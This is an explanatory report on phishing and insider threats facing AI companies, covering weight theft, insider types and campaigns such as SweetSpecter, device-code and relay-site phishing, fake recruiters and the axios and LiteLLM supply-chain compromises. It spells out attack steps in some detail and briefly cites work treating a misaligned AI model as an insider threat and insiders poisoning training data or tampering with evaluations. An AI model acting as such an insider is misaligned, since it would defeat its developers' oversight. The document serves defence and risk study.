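# Phishing and insider risk at AI companies

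## What AI companies protect, and the people who have access to it

Phishing and insider risk are two ways a company can lose control of its secrets or systems through people. In phishing, an outsider uses a message, phone call or website to deceive someone into giving up access or running harmful software. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person or a small group. Insider risk comes from people who already have access, such as an employee who accidentally posts a password in public or a contractor who sells files to a competitor. Banks and defence firms have dealt with both problems for decades. The problems are acute for AI companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because much of what they own is files, some of which are very expensive to make but cheap to copy.

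### What there is to steal or spoil

The most valuable files hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, describes the weights as effectively a single computer file, and says that obtaining it is as good as having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

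*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI-related threats, quotes a judgement by the security researcher Sella Nevo and colleagues: in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model and the software that goes around it. A stolen model also becomes outdated, and it doesn't give the thief the ability to build the next one. That ability lies mostly in the training code and in the staff's knowledge of which methods worked.

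AI companies protect more than model weights. Other assets can lose their value in different ways, and an intruder who alters an asset can do as much harm as one who copies it.

| Asset | What a thief gains from a copy | What can follow if someone alters it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | A working model without the cost of training it, and the freedom to strip out its safeguards | Hidden faults in a product that many customers use |
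| Training code and methods | Know-how for building the next model, including which experiments failed | Weaker models, or safety tests that give false results |
| Designs for chips and clusters (the linked machines that train models) | A shortcut to faster and cheaper computing | Slow, unreliable or insecure machines |
| Unreleased plans | Time to match a product before its launch | Decisions that rest on false figures |
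| Customer data | Material for fraud, blackmail or more phishing | Wrong records, and customers who stop trusting the service |
| Credentials | Whatever the rightful holder can reach | Staff who cannot log in, or a spare account for the intruder |

AI companies protect their chip and cluster designs, the kind of material at issue in the US prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

The risks in the right-hand column get less attention than theft, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) gives them equal weight. It lists ways a rogue employee could spoil a model during training: poisoning the data, tampering with the tests, or corrupting the code and the automated graders that score the model's answers. Companies increasingly use one model to help make the next, so a fault could carry over and compound, and according to the guide,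 staff may find it hard to detect.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked what the field most needs. They rated a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring Irregular business, though the deterrence strategy is not an obvious example.

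Unlike everything else in the table, credentials are something hardly anyone wants for their own sake. A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key or token. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies it may not need a password. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service in the key owner's name. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a code on a phone.

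### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found no confirmed and publicly documented case of such a theft as of December 2025. No case seems to have been publicly confirmed in 2026 either.

It is unclear how reassuring this finding is, because a theft may have happened without becoming public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company might never notice the loss, and a company that did notice would have reasons to keep quiet. The finding also covers only theft, and the same review names leakage as another way for weights to get out. Attackers have reached other things at these companies. One group, for example, infiltrated Microsoft's email systems.

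The theft of a model's weights would have different stakes from an ordinary trade-secret case. A company that offers its model as an online service can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off a user, but it cannot do this with a stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves could remove the safeguards from the most capable models and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that a developer faces.

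Defences vary considerably between companies. Some developers have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which put "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of the security level the company was then working to. An insider backed by a foreign intelligence service would be the clearest example.

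### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a reference page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider broadly, as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include employees, contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. The definition also covers people who have left. An engineer who left last month may have handed in her badge, but she still knows how the company trains its models, and her account may still be open.

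CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has studied insiders since 2001, uses a similar definition. In the seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) define insider threat as the potential for someone with past or present authorised access to critical assets to use that access in a way that could harm the organisation, "either maliciously or unintentionally". They use "insider risk" more narrowly, to mean how likely such an event is and how much damage it would do. The distinction helps companies decide how to spend their budgets, because they cannot prevent every incident and have to decide which losses would harm them most.

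Neither definition requires bad intent. Both organisations also include workplace violence, which has little to do with AI. CISA revised its main insider threat guide on September 9, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new edition covers remote work, difficult dismissals and the use of AI to deceive staff in more detail.

People who work in security often sort insiders into three kinds:

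- A careless insider causes harm without intending to.
- A malicious insider knowingly misuses access to steal, spy or sabotage.
- A compromised insider is someone whose account or device an outsider controls, usually after deceiving them.

Rex Booth, the security chief of the software company SailPoint, gives much the same division in Security Magazine. CISA's own list differs, separating intentional threats from unintentional ones, which it splits into negligence and accidents. It also includes collusive threats, in which an insider works with someone outside, and third-party threats, which come from contractors and vendors. It has no separate category for compromised insiders, and it counts an employee opening an infected attachment in a phishing email as an accident.

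*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI model whose goals depart from what its developers intended can pose the same risk as a person with the same access. Here, "insider" refers only to people.

### One engineer, three incidents

Suppose Mara, an engineer who works on training runs at an AI company, puts some of her code on a public website for a friend to use and forgets that one file contains an API key. She meant no harm, so she is a careless insider. CISA would call this an accident, or negligence if she knew the rule about keys and ignored it. CERT would call it an unintentional incident.

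If Mara instead copied a file describing the company's training methods and sold it to a competitor, she would be a malicious insider under any classification. If the competitor had recruited her to do it, CISA would call it a collusive threat. CERT would record the case as theft of intellectual property.

In another version of the example, Mara receives a message that appears to come from the company's IT desk. She follows the link and types her password and login code into a page that looks exactly like the real one, and a stranger is soon using her account. By intent alone, she would count as a careless insider, which is how CISA's list classifies her. But the stranger does mean harm and now has access to the company's systems, which is why it makes sense to treat compromised insiders as a separate category.

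The company should respond differently in each case. After the slip with the key, it cancels the key and checks whether anyone used it. After the sale, it closes Mara's account and preserves evidence for its lawyers. After the false login, it has to remove an intruder, whose session token may still work after a password change. It also needs Mara's help to find out what she clicked and when, and it will learn this late if it treats her as a culprit.

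The three labels can overlap, and they describe incidents better than they describe people. If a stranger finds the key in Mara's public code and uses it, her careless mistake becomes a compromise, even though nobody deceived her. If she sells her password instead of the file, the buyer does in her account just what a phisher would do, but she is malicious.

A company watching its own systems may not know at first whether it is seeing malice, a mistake or a stolen account. Booth says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that malice is very hard to distinguish from the other two when someone uses legitimate credentials. SailPoint sells software for managing identities, so Booth has an interest in the problem looking hard, but the point still holds because it follows from how logins work.

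### How phishing gives an outsider an insider's access

A login system gives anyone with a valid credential the access that belongs to that account. An attacker who phishes an employee's credential therefore no longer needs to find a way through the company's outer defences. The attacker can read what the employee can read, start the jobs the employee can start, and write to colleagues from the employee's address. The attacker doesn't yet know where things are or how people normally behave, but a few hours with the company's internal documents may supply some of that knowledge.

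This is why it makes sense to study phishing and insider risk together. CISA linked them in January 2026, when it warned that simple human errors can "open the door to vulnerabilities that adversaries can exploit", according to a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource*. Delaney and colleagues exclude most attacks by outsiders from their guide, but under insider threats they ask whether a company trains its staff to recognise phishing, and whether employees who believe someone is targeting them have a confidential way to report it.

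Some defences reduce both phishing and insider risk. If an employee's account cannot open the model weights, neither the employee nor a phisher who takes over the account can use it to steal them. Other defences address only one of these risks. A login that fake websites cannot capture would stop the phisher but not an employee who decides to sell the weights, and background checks address only insider risk.

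### How much access different people have

What a phisher gains therefore depends on whose login they steal. Delaney and colleagues separate three levels of access to a company's internal models: sending requests to a model, fine-tuning it (changing its behaviour with further training), and reaching the weights themselves. They propose that companies count the employees and contractors at each level, and also those who can use versions with reduced safety filters, which companies keep for testing. Their guide is a template for reporting and has no figures from real companies. It also recommends that companies give such details to regulators in confidence, because the details could help a malicious insider. Outsiders therefore have little information about how many people at a given company could copy its best model.

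In general, access probably depends more on a person's job than on their type of contract. Among employees, the researchers and engineers who run training jobs need the code and the clusters, and some of them need the weights. A salesperson needs customer records and product plans, but not model files. Contractors usually get access for one task, and how much they get varies widely. A person who labels data may see only a web page, while an outside administrator who maintains servers can have more control over them than most employees. Interns usually stay briefly and work on one project, but an intern on a research team may still need the same code as everyone else there. A new intern has also had little time to learn what a normal request from the IT desk looks like.

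Even the lowest level of access is useful to an attacker, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before its release in 2023. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. During those weeks, anyone who took over an account with access to the model could have used it without copying any files.

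## How a phishing attack on technical staff proceeds

The best-documented phishing attempt on an AI company's staff took place in May 2024. A group that security researchers call SweetSpecter emailed a small number of OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attached file would have given the group control of their computers. Proofpoint, which sells email security, described the attempt in its *Security Brief* on May 16, 2024, without naming the target. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter*, published that October, named OpenAI as the target.

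A phishing attack on technical staff has five stages. The attacker chooses a target, invents a pretext (a believable reason for making contact), delivers a message, captures a device or a login, and uses it to reach more valuable systems. The attacker must complete all five stages but can try again after a failure. As far as anyone has reported, SweetSpecter got no further than delivery.

### Choosing a target

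The attacker needs names, roles and working email addresses, most of which are public for technical staff. Research papers often print authors' email addresses, code repositories show who wrote which part of a program, and professional profiles give a person's team and start date. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in the May 2024 campaign, all of whom appeared from public sources to be directly connected to one leading US AI organisation. In the handful of campaigns it had seen with the same malware, almost all the recipients' addresses seemed to be publicly available.

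Public traces go out of date, and they show who worked on a project but not who can open the model weights today. Some attackers check that an address exists before writing to it. In a large campaign that Microsoft described in April 2026, they typically did this 10 to 15 days ahead. A company can do little at this stage, because researchers build their careers on publishing under their own names.

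### The pretext

SweetSpecter's pretext suited its targets. A company with a popular product gets genuine complaints every day, and the document inside the attachment listed what looked like ChatGPT error messages. Proofpoint noted that the sender wanted to reach "technical personnel", which gave a plausible reason for writing to engineers. But engineers don't normally handle customer support, least of all through their personal email. Anyone who passed the message to the support team unopened would have ended the attempt.

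Attackers can also impersonate someone the target would like to hear from. In October 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported Proofpoint's findings on campaigns against US policy researchers who work on AI. The hackers approached the researchers under prominent people's names, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. One pretext was an invitation to join an AI policy advisory committee, according to *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* (Woollacott, 2026). The hackers wanted insight into US strategy and regulation, according to *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026).

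The attackers impersonated an Anthropic employee to target these researchers, who did not work at AI companies. A recipient can defeat this kind of pretext by contacting the supposed sender at an address they already had. Attackers use fake job offers in a similar way against developers, and AI now makes personalized messages easy to write.

### Delivery

The message then has to reach the person. SweetSpecter emailed a compressed archive from a free account to both the work and personal addresses of some OpenAI employees. OpenAI heard about the emails from an outside source whose security team had spotted them. OpenAI's security staff then contacted the employees they believed the group had targeted, and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of company mailboxes.

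That is good evidence about the work accounts, although OpenAI was reporting on its own defences. OpenAI said the attempts failed, but it gave no separate outcome for the personal accounts, which a company's mail filter doesn't cover. People may also read personal email on a work laptop.

The tip was useful even though the filter had worked. If a filter blocks an email without notifying employees, they may never learn that a particular group is targeting them, and the next attempt may come through another channel.

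### Capturing the device

If an employee had opened the file inside the archive, the list of error messages would have appeared while a remote access trojan called SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. This kind of program lets someone elsewhere operate the computer. Cisco Talos, the security research group that first reported SugarGh0st in November 2023, found that it could give an attacker full control of the machine, record keystrokes, use the webcam and run other programs. OpenAI adds that it could take screenshots and copy data out. On an engineer's laptop, that data could include source code, API keys and the browser's session tokens.

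The attack works only if the employee opens the file on the right kind of computer. SugarGh0st is Windows malware, so it would probably have done nothing on a Mac. The malware also has to get past the laptop's security software and connect to the attacker's server. Proofpoint considered neither the malware nor the method technically sophisticated, and noted that the method closely matched one Cisco Talos had already published, which gave defenders something to look for.

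### Moving to more valuable systems

SweetSpecter is not known to have reached the last stage, so the evidence on that stage comes from attacks on other organisations. In a May 2026 alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) described groups that steal data and demand money for it. Many companies use single sign-on, in which one login opens many services. With one such login, these groups move through email, document stores, customer records and personnel systems. They copy data with the services' own export functions and typically install no malware, so security software on the laptop has little to detect.

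In Microsoft's April report, some attackers registered a device of their own within ten minutes of taking over an account, which gave them lasting access. Others waited several hours before copying email or creating mailbox rules, which can hide messages from the account's owner. The attackers compromised many accounts but concentrated on people in financial, executive or administrative roles, and searched their email for invoices and wire transfers. At an AI company, an intruder would presumably look for the people who run training jobs and search their messages for keys and instructions.

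The attempt can still fail at this point if the account gives access to little of value, or if someone notices an unusual export. An employee who reports a suspicious login within minutes may also prevent most of the damage. Microsoft recommends temporarily disabling the whole account, because it found that ending a user's sessions in the standard way often leaves existing access tokens working for up to an hour.

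### Who SweetSpecter is

The two primary reports describe the same attack. OpenAI names the group, dates the emails to May 2024 and reproduces one that Proofpoint supplied. The attachment in OpenAI's account, "some problems.zip", also appears in Proofpoint's list of technical traces.

There is less evidence about the group's origin. SugarGh0st is a customised version of an older program that Chinese-speaking attackers typically use, and Cisco Talos had found signs that its operators worked in Chinese. Proofpoint saw the same signs in the group's earlier campaigns but had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution. It could not link the campaigns to a specific state objective with high confidence.

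Proofpoint thought the group was probably after non-public information about generative AI, judging by its choice of targets and the email's AI theme. It also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of May 8, 2024 on US plans to limit Chinese access to the technology. The timing is weak evidence of a possible motive.

OpenAI calls the group a "suspected China-based adversary" but presents no separate evidence about where it is based. Proofpoint helped with the case, so OpenAI's report shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Proofpoint's. The malware, SugarGh0st, doesn't reliably identify the group either, because several groups may share it. In June 2024, Cisco Talos took the AI campaign as a sign that attackers were using SugarGh0st against a wider range of targets.

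Press coverage varied in how specifically it attributed the attack. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) described the attackers only as "Chinese-speaking", while Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, connected the attempt to concerns about "bad actors in Beijing". The primary reports support the conclusion that the operators spoke Chinese and were interested in AI, but don't establish that a government sent them.

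While tracing the group's infrastructure, OpenAI found and banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users had asked about software vulnerabilities, requested help with code, and wanted to know which subjects would interest government employees. OpenAI concluded that its models had given the group nothing it could not have found in public resources, though the company has an interest in that conclusion.

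AI companies are now preparing for state spies, whatever the truth about SweetSpecter. In November, Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA.

### Relay sites

Many attackers target an employee's login instead of using malware. They can do this with a relay site even when the company uses multi-factor authentication. The employee follows a link to what looks like the normal login page, but the attacker's server sits between the employee and the real service. The server passes the employee's password to the service and passes the request for a login code back to the employee. The employee enters the code, and the login succeeds. The service then issues a session token, which the attacker's server copies, and the attacker can use the token to take over the account.

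Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of this type in May. Between April 14 and 16, the attackers targeted more than 35,000 users at over 13,000 organisations in 26 countries. About 92 percent of the targets were in the United States, and 11 percent were in technology and software. The emails looked like internal notices about a review of the employee's conduct, and led through several intermediate pages to a Microsoft login. Microsoft does not say how many accounts the attackers captured.

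A relay site needs its own web address, so a careful employee can notice that the address is wrong, but few people check when they think they face a disciplinary case. A passkey stops the relay because it works only on the genuine site. After a successful attack, the company may still see one user active in two regions within minutes, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists as a warning sign.

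### Logins by device code

Typing a password on a television or a printer is awkward, so some services offer another way to log in. The device displays a short code, which the user enters on the service's website from a phone or laptop. The service then logs in whichever device requested the code, even if that device belongs to an attacker.

The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) sets out the attack in four steps:

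1. The attacker sends an email that imitates a document-sharing service and contains a code, with instructions to enter it on a Microsoft page.
2. The employee goes to the page, which really is Microsoft's, and enters the code. This authorises the attacker's device.
3. Microsoft issues tokens for the employee's account to that device.
4. The attacker reads the employee's email and files without needing the password or a further login code.

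Checking the web address doesn't help, because the address is correct. Each code expires after 15 minutes, so when older attacks put the code in the email itself, anyone who read it half an hour late was safe. Microsoft reported in April that attackers were generating the code only when the target clicked the link, which removed most of that protection. A more dependable defense is to block this type of login wherever a company doesn't need it, as both Microsoft and the FBI advise. Few engineers will ever need it for their work accounts.

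Attackers have also combined the two methods. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* (November 2026) reports that the security company Push Security found websites for fake AI events. One advertised an Anthropic presentation at a real conference. Visitors who chose to log in with Microsoft got a device code and then a relay page, while those who chose Google went straight to a relay page. Push did not know how people reached the sites. Okta, which sells login software, found that attacks using the same relay service start with a phishing email.

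### Telephone calls

In one form of telephone phishing, the caller pretends to be from the company's IT department, tells an employee that their login needs an urgent change, and directs them to a fake page while still on the line. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), by Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes criminals who combined such calls with login pages that carried the victim company's branding. They then enrolled their own devices for multi-factor authentication so they could approve later logins themselves.

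The caller may instead pretend to be an employee and phone the help desk. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reports several recent incidents in which callers persuaded support staff to reset multi-factor authentication or register a new device. The account holders made no mistake and may have known nothing about the calls. The caller needs enough personal detail to sound convincing, and a conference biography or professional profile could supply some of it.

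Both kinds of call fail if the person who answers hangs up and rings back on a number from the company directory. This is hard to do because the caller has usually invented an emergency, and support staff are there to help people who are locked out. The Canadian agency recommends stricter identity checks and an approval step for resets, so that the decision doesn't rest on one person's judgement of a voice. It also advises employees that genuine IT staff should never ask for a password or login code.

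### Invitations to a fake company account

An attack on Push Security in June 2026 fits none of these patterns. *We coined the poisoned tenant attack in 2023* (Jennings, 2026) gives a first-hand account. Several employees received emails from OpenAI inviting them to join an organisation named "Push Security Inc". OpenAI's systems had sent the emails from OpenAI's normal address, but a stranger had created the organisation, using Push Security's name for it and the name of Push Security's chief executive for the account.

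Jennings, who works in research at Push, accepted an invitation to see what would happen. It took one click and no password, even in a browser where he had not logged in. He found that every invited employee had the "Owner" role and that someone had attached a Visa card, which Push suspects was stolen. Because billing was already set up, nobody would have had to ask who at the company was paying.

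Push thinks the attacker wanted employees to mistake this for the company's official account and start working in it. As the account's administrator, the attacker could then have collected what employees entered, such as source code or internal plans. This motive is a guess, though it explains the expense better than ordinary spam would. The employee gives up information instead of a login, so a strong login method offers no protection.

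The attempt failed because staff recognised it immediately. Some of the addresses were also wrong, and no other employee had accepted. OpenAI's email included a warning that the inviter's address didn't match the company's, but Jennings considers it easy to miss. Push sells products that monitor this sort of activity, so it has an obvious interest in publicising the threat. However, some of its customers also received such invitations, and the news site BleepingComputer reported attempts on cybersecurity firms, according to a summary in OffSeq's *Cybersecurity firms targeted by fraudulent OpenAI organization invites*.

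Attackers have also used this method on services other than OpenAI's. In September, *AI Workspace Impersonation* (Goldenberg, 2026) described how employees of a medical technology company received invitations to a fake company workspace on Claude, again sent through the provider's real systems. Kaspersky had reported a cruder version in January, in which scammers used OpenAI's invitation emails to send links and fraudulent phone numbers.

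### Attacks that only borrow an AI company's name

In the invitation cases, attackers misused OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, but the targets worked elsewhere. Most phishing that mentions an AI company also targets people who work elsewhere. *Be careful where you click* (Hale, 2026) reported that by July 2026 ChatGPT had joined Microsoft and Google among the most impersonated brands online. In September, *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (Pogorelec, 2026) described an email with a false bill for $23.80 that led to a copy of OpenAI's login page. A password stolen this way gives access to one customer's account and chats, but not to OpenAI's own systems unless the customer works there and uses the same password for both.

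In June 2026, Microsoft published details of four such campaigns and said that none of them involved a break-in at the companies whose names the attackers used.

| Borrowed name | Date in 2026 | Scale | What the attackers sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, in a false payment notice | May 5 | 4,500 emails, 97 percent of them to South Africa | Card and personal details |
| Claude, in a false notice of a rule violation | April 20 to 22 | Targets at more than 2,000 organisations | Probably session tokens, through a relay site |
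| DeepSeek V4, in a false installer | From April 24 | Not known | Data stored on the victim's computer |
| An invented "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" | March 13 | More than 66,000 devices | Data stored on the victim's computer |

The last page of the Claude campaign went offline before Microsoft could examine it, so the company inferred the relay site from similarities to other attacks. The ChatGPT emails were part of a larger operation that sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day. The plugin campaign seems to have started on free film websites, so most of the devices involved probably belonged to private individuals.

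Even these campaigns can reach a company's systems if an employee falls for one at work. In *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms*, Sultan (2026) reported that the security company ANY.RUN analyzed 1,258 suspicious samples and found fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads stealing corporate logins and browser session data.

The DeepSeek campaign deserves particular attention from AI companies because people who search for a rival's weights in the week of their release are quite likely to work on AI. Nobody has reported a victim at an AI company, however. The attackers set up a convincing page on GitHub, the code-sharing site, within hours of the Chinese developer DeepSeek previewing its new model. The first victim downloaded the file about four hours later. On April 28, the fake page was Bing's top result for a search for the model's weights on GitHub, ahead of the official page on another site.

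## Fake recruiters and tampered software aimed at developers

The fake DeepSeek page caught people who were looking for code to run. Developers do this every working day when they download other people's projects, install packages (code published for reuse) and try out programs. A company can tell its accountants never to run an unknown program, but developers couldn't do much of their work under that rule.

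Developers' machines also hold more credentials than most. Keys for code repositories, databases and cloud accounts often sit in ordinary files, because that is where the tools look for them, and at an AI company some of those keys may give access to the training clusters. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, listed the files that one piece of malware searched for in March 2026, which included database passwords, command histories and many cryptocurrency wallets. DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) points out that an attacker who gets a developer to run a harmful project gains entry, runs code and collects credentials in a single step.

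### The coding test

Mateo Sanguino (2026), in *Social Engineering Attacks Using Technical Job Interviews*, reconstructed an attempt that a developer stopped at the last moment. It went as follows:

1. A man presenting himself as a software company's chief blockchain officer wrote to the developer on LinkedIn about a job. The company's page there had posts, branding and several connected employees.
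2. He invited the developer to a technical interview through Calendly, an ordinary scheduling service.
3. He sent a test project, complete with documentation, and gave the developer 30 minutes to review it before the interview.
4. Among the project's routine functions for managing users, someone had hidden 390 characters of code. On starting the project, the developer would have fetched a second program from the internet, built to steal credentials, files and cryptocurrency wallets.

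The developer had already made small corrections and was ready to start the project. He stopped the attack by first asking the AI assistant in his code editor to look for anything suspicious, such as code that read files it didn't need. The second program was online for only about 24 hours, so a victim who grew suspicious later in the week would have had little to examine.

In Mateo Sanguino's tests of the hidden code, 62 antivirus engines at first found nothing wrong with the malware. He also gave the fragment to ten language models, and several, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised it as malicious. But judging a fragment that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole project. The developer's own check was that harder test, but it is only one case. Mateo Sanguino says attackers can still mislead AI assistants by spreading the code over several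 files or giving it innocent names.

### Contagious Interview

Security researchers call one such North Korean campaign, first documented in November 2023, Contagious Interview. Recorded Future's *PurpleBravo's Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain* links 3,136 internet addresses to likely targets between August 2024 and September 2025. It also identifies twenty organisations as possible victims, in AI and several other industries. Recorded Future treats North Koreans who seek jobs under false identities as a separate operation, though some people may work in both.

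In several of these cases, the candidate had probably run the harmful code on a work computer. The victim was then the candidate's current employer, which had no part in the interview. An employee in this position also has a reason not to report the infection, since doing so means admitting to a job search.

Other counts measure different things. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Targeted Hundreds in Fake Job Interview Attacks* cites research by SentinelOne and Validin that found at least 230 people were targeted in early 2025. In September 2026, the US, Japan, Germany and Australia warned that a North Korean group they call WaterPlum had infected more than 30,000 devices by posing as employers (Starks, 2026, *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*). TechSpot's *Hackers use fake coding tests to infect 30,000 devices* puts the stolen cryptocurrency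 at $10 million. The number of infected devices is the closest of these to a count of victims, because an internet address can belong to a whole office and many people who receive an offer never run any code.

Developers who aren't looking for a job can also be targets. In April and May 2026, a suspected North Korean group sent more than 250 emails to developers at nearly 100 organisations, according to WireByte's *North Korea Linked Group Targets Developers with Fake Job Offers* (2026). In some emails the group offered a job, and in others it asked for a code review, which is a normal favour between programmers.

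Most of these campaigns seem intended to steal cryptocurrency, and none of the counts shows how many targets work at companies that build large models. At least one operation targeted AI staff. SecuriTricks' *Inside DPRK's Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025) summarises research on a fake interview website that listed jobs at well-known technology companies. The malware reached applicants when they tried to record a video introduction.

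### Graphalgo

In Graphalgo, a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs described in February 2026, the test project itself looked clean but relied on a harmful dependency, a package that the project needed in order to run. Setting up the project automatically installed the dependency from npm or PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Candidates had instructions to run, debug and improve the project, but the attack was complete by the time they had run it.

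The campaign had been active since May 2025. Several developers confirmed to ReversingLabs that recruiters or job advertisements had led them to the tests, but the firm gives no total. Some of the recruiters seemed to be real people, whom the attackers may have hired. One answered ReversingLabs quickly, then stopped replying when asked about the company behind the job.

When a fake company was exposed, the attackers easily replaced it and kept using the same malware. After the February report, they deactivated a false recruiter's profile, waited about a month and started again. Zanki (2026), in *Graphalgo fake recruiter campaign returns*, found that the attackers had registered one of their companies with the state of Florida, so a candidate who checked the company register would have found a genuine entry.

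ReversingLabs attributes Graphalgo to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team, mainly because the methods resemble the group's earlier work. The timestamps on the code also match North Korea's time zone, but Japan and South Korea share that zone, so the timestamps are weak evidence by themselves.

### Video calls with impersonated executives

Some attackers arrange a call instead of a coding test. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes an intrusion that Mandiant investigated at a financial technology company. The attackers had taken over an executive's Telegram account, which they used to befriend the victim before sending an invitation to what looked like a Zoom meeting.

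The victim reported seeing what appeared to be an AI-generated deepfake video of another company's chief executive. The meeting page then faked a sound problem and offered commands to fix it, one of which installed malware. Mandiant found seven families of malware on the victim's Mac, an unusually large number, but recovered no evidence that could confirm the use of AI. The attack relied on the fake sound problem and could have worked with an ordinary recording.

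In November 2026, the FBI said that a North Korea-linked operation had stolen over $400 million in cryptocurrency using fake video calls, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026).

### The axios maintainer

A similar call gave attackers control of axios, a software package that companies worldwide use in their programs to exchange data over the web. Its main version typically gets more than 100 million downloads a week. The attackers targeted its lead maintainer, who has the most authority over the project and its releases.

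*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the maintainer's published account of the attack. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as a company's founder contacted the maintainer. The maintainer joined a convincing Slack workspace with company branding, channels full of shared posts and profiles of supposed colleagues, and later a Microsoft Teams meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. A message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date, and the maintainer installed the supposed update, which was a remote access trojan. Zanki reports that the same campaign targeted at least one other well-known maintainer.

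The attackers used the maintainer's credentials to publish a malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on March 31, 2026, and a second about 40 minutes later. Each version brought in an extra package that installed a backdoor. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attribute the attack to UNC1069, the group behind the fake Zoom meeting, because it used an updated version of the group's malware and servers that overlapped with its earlier operations.

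Outsiders spotted the problem at around 01:00 and posted warnings on the project's page, but the attackers used the stolen account to delete them. Datadog Security Labs found that a second maintainer could not remove the attackers because the stolen account had higher permissions. The maintainer contacted npm directly, and npm removed the bad versions at 03:15, just under three hours after they became available. Having a second person with the same permissions as the stolen account might have shortened the exposure.

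Even so, the security company Wiz found the bad versions in roughly 3 percent of the environments it had scanned, according to Axios' *North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack* (2026).

OpenAI was among the companies affected. An automated process that it used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran the bad version. The process had access to the certificate that shows a program comes from OpenAI, which a thief could have used to make malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably failed to take the certificate, because of the order in which the steps ran. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and asked all its Mac users to update. It found no sign that anyone had reached user data or its intellectual property.

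### LiteLLM and Mercor

A week earlier, attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI services from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. No published account of the LiteLLM attack describes anyone being deceived, though the two incidents are outwardly similar.

The attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. A group called TeamPCP abused one of Trivy's automated workflows on GitHub, according to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. LiteLLM's build system automatically ran whatever version of Trivy was current. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the heads of LiteLLM, say they believe the tampered scanner could read the keys for publishing new releases, which the company had stored as permanent secrets in the same environment. They believe the attackers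 then used those keys to publish two bad versions of LiteLLM on March 24.

Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours, for a package downloaded roughly 3.4 million times a day. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* places the discovery 69 minutes after the first release, which is hard to reconcile with the 40-minute figure. The malware was discovered partly by luck, when a fault in it crashed a researcher's machine.

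The best-known victim is Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, later put the number at more than 2,500.

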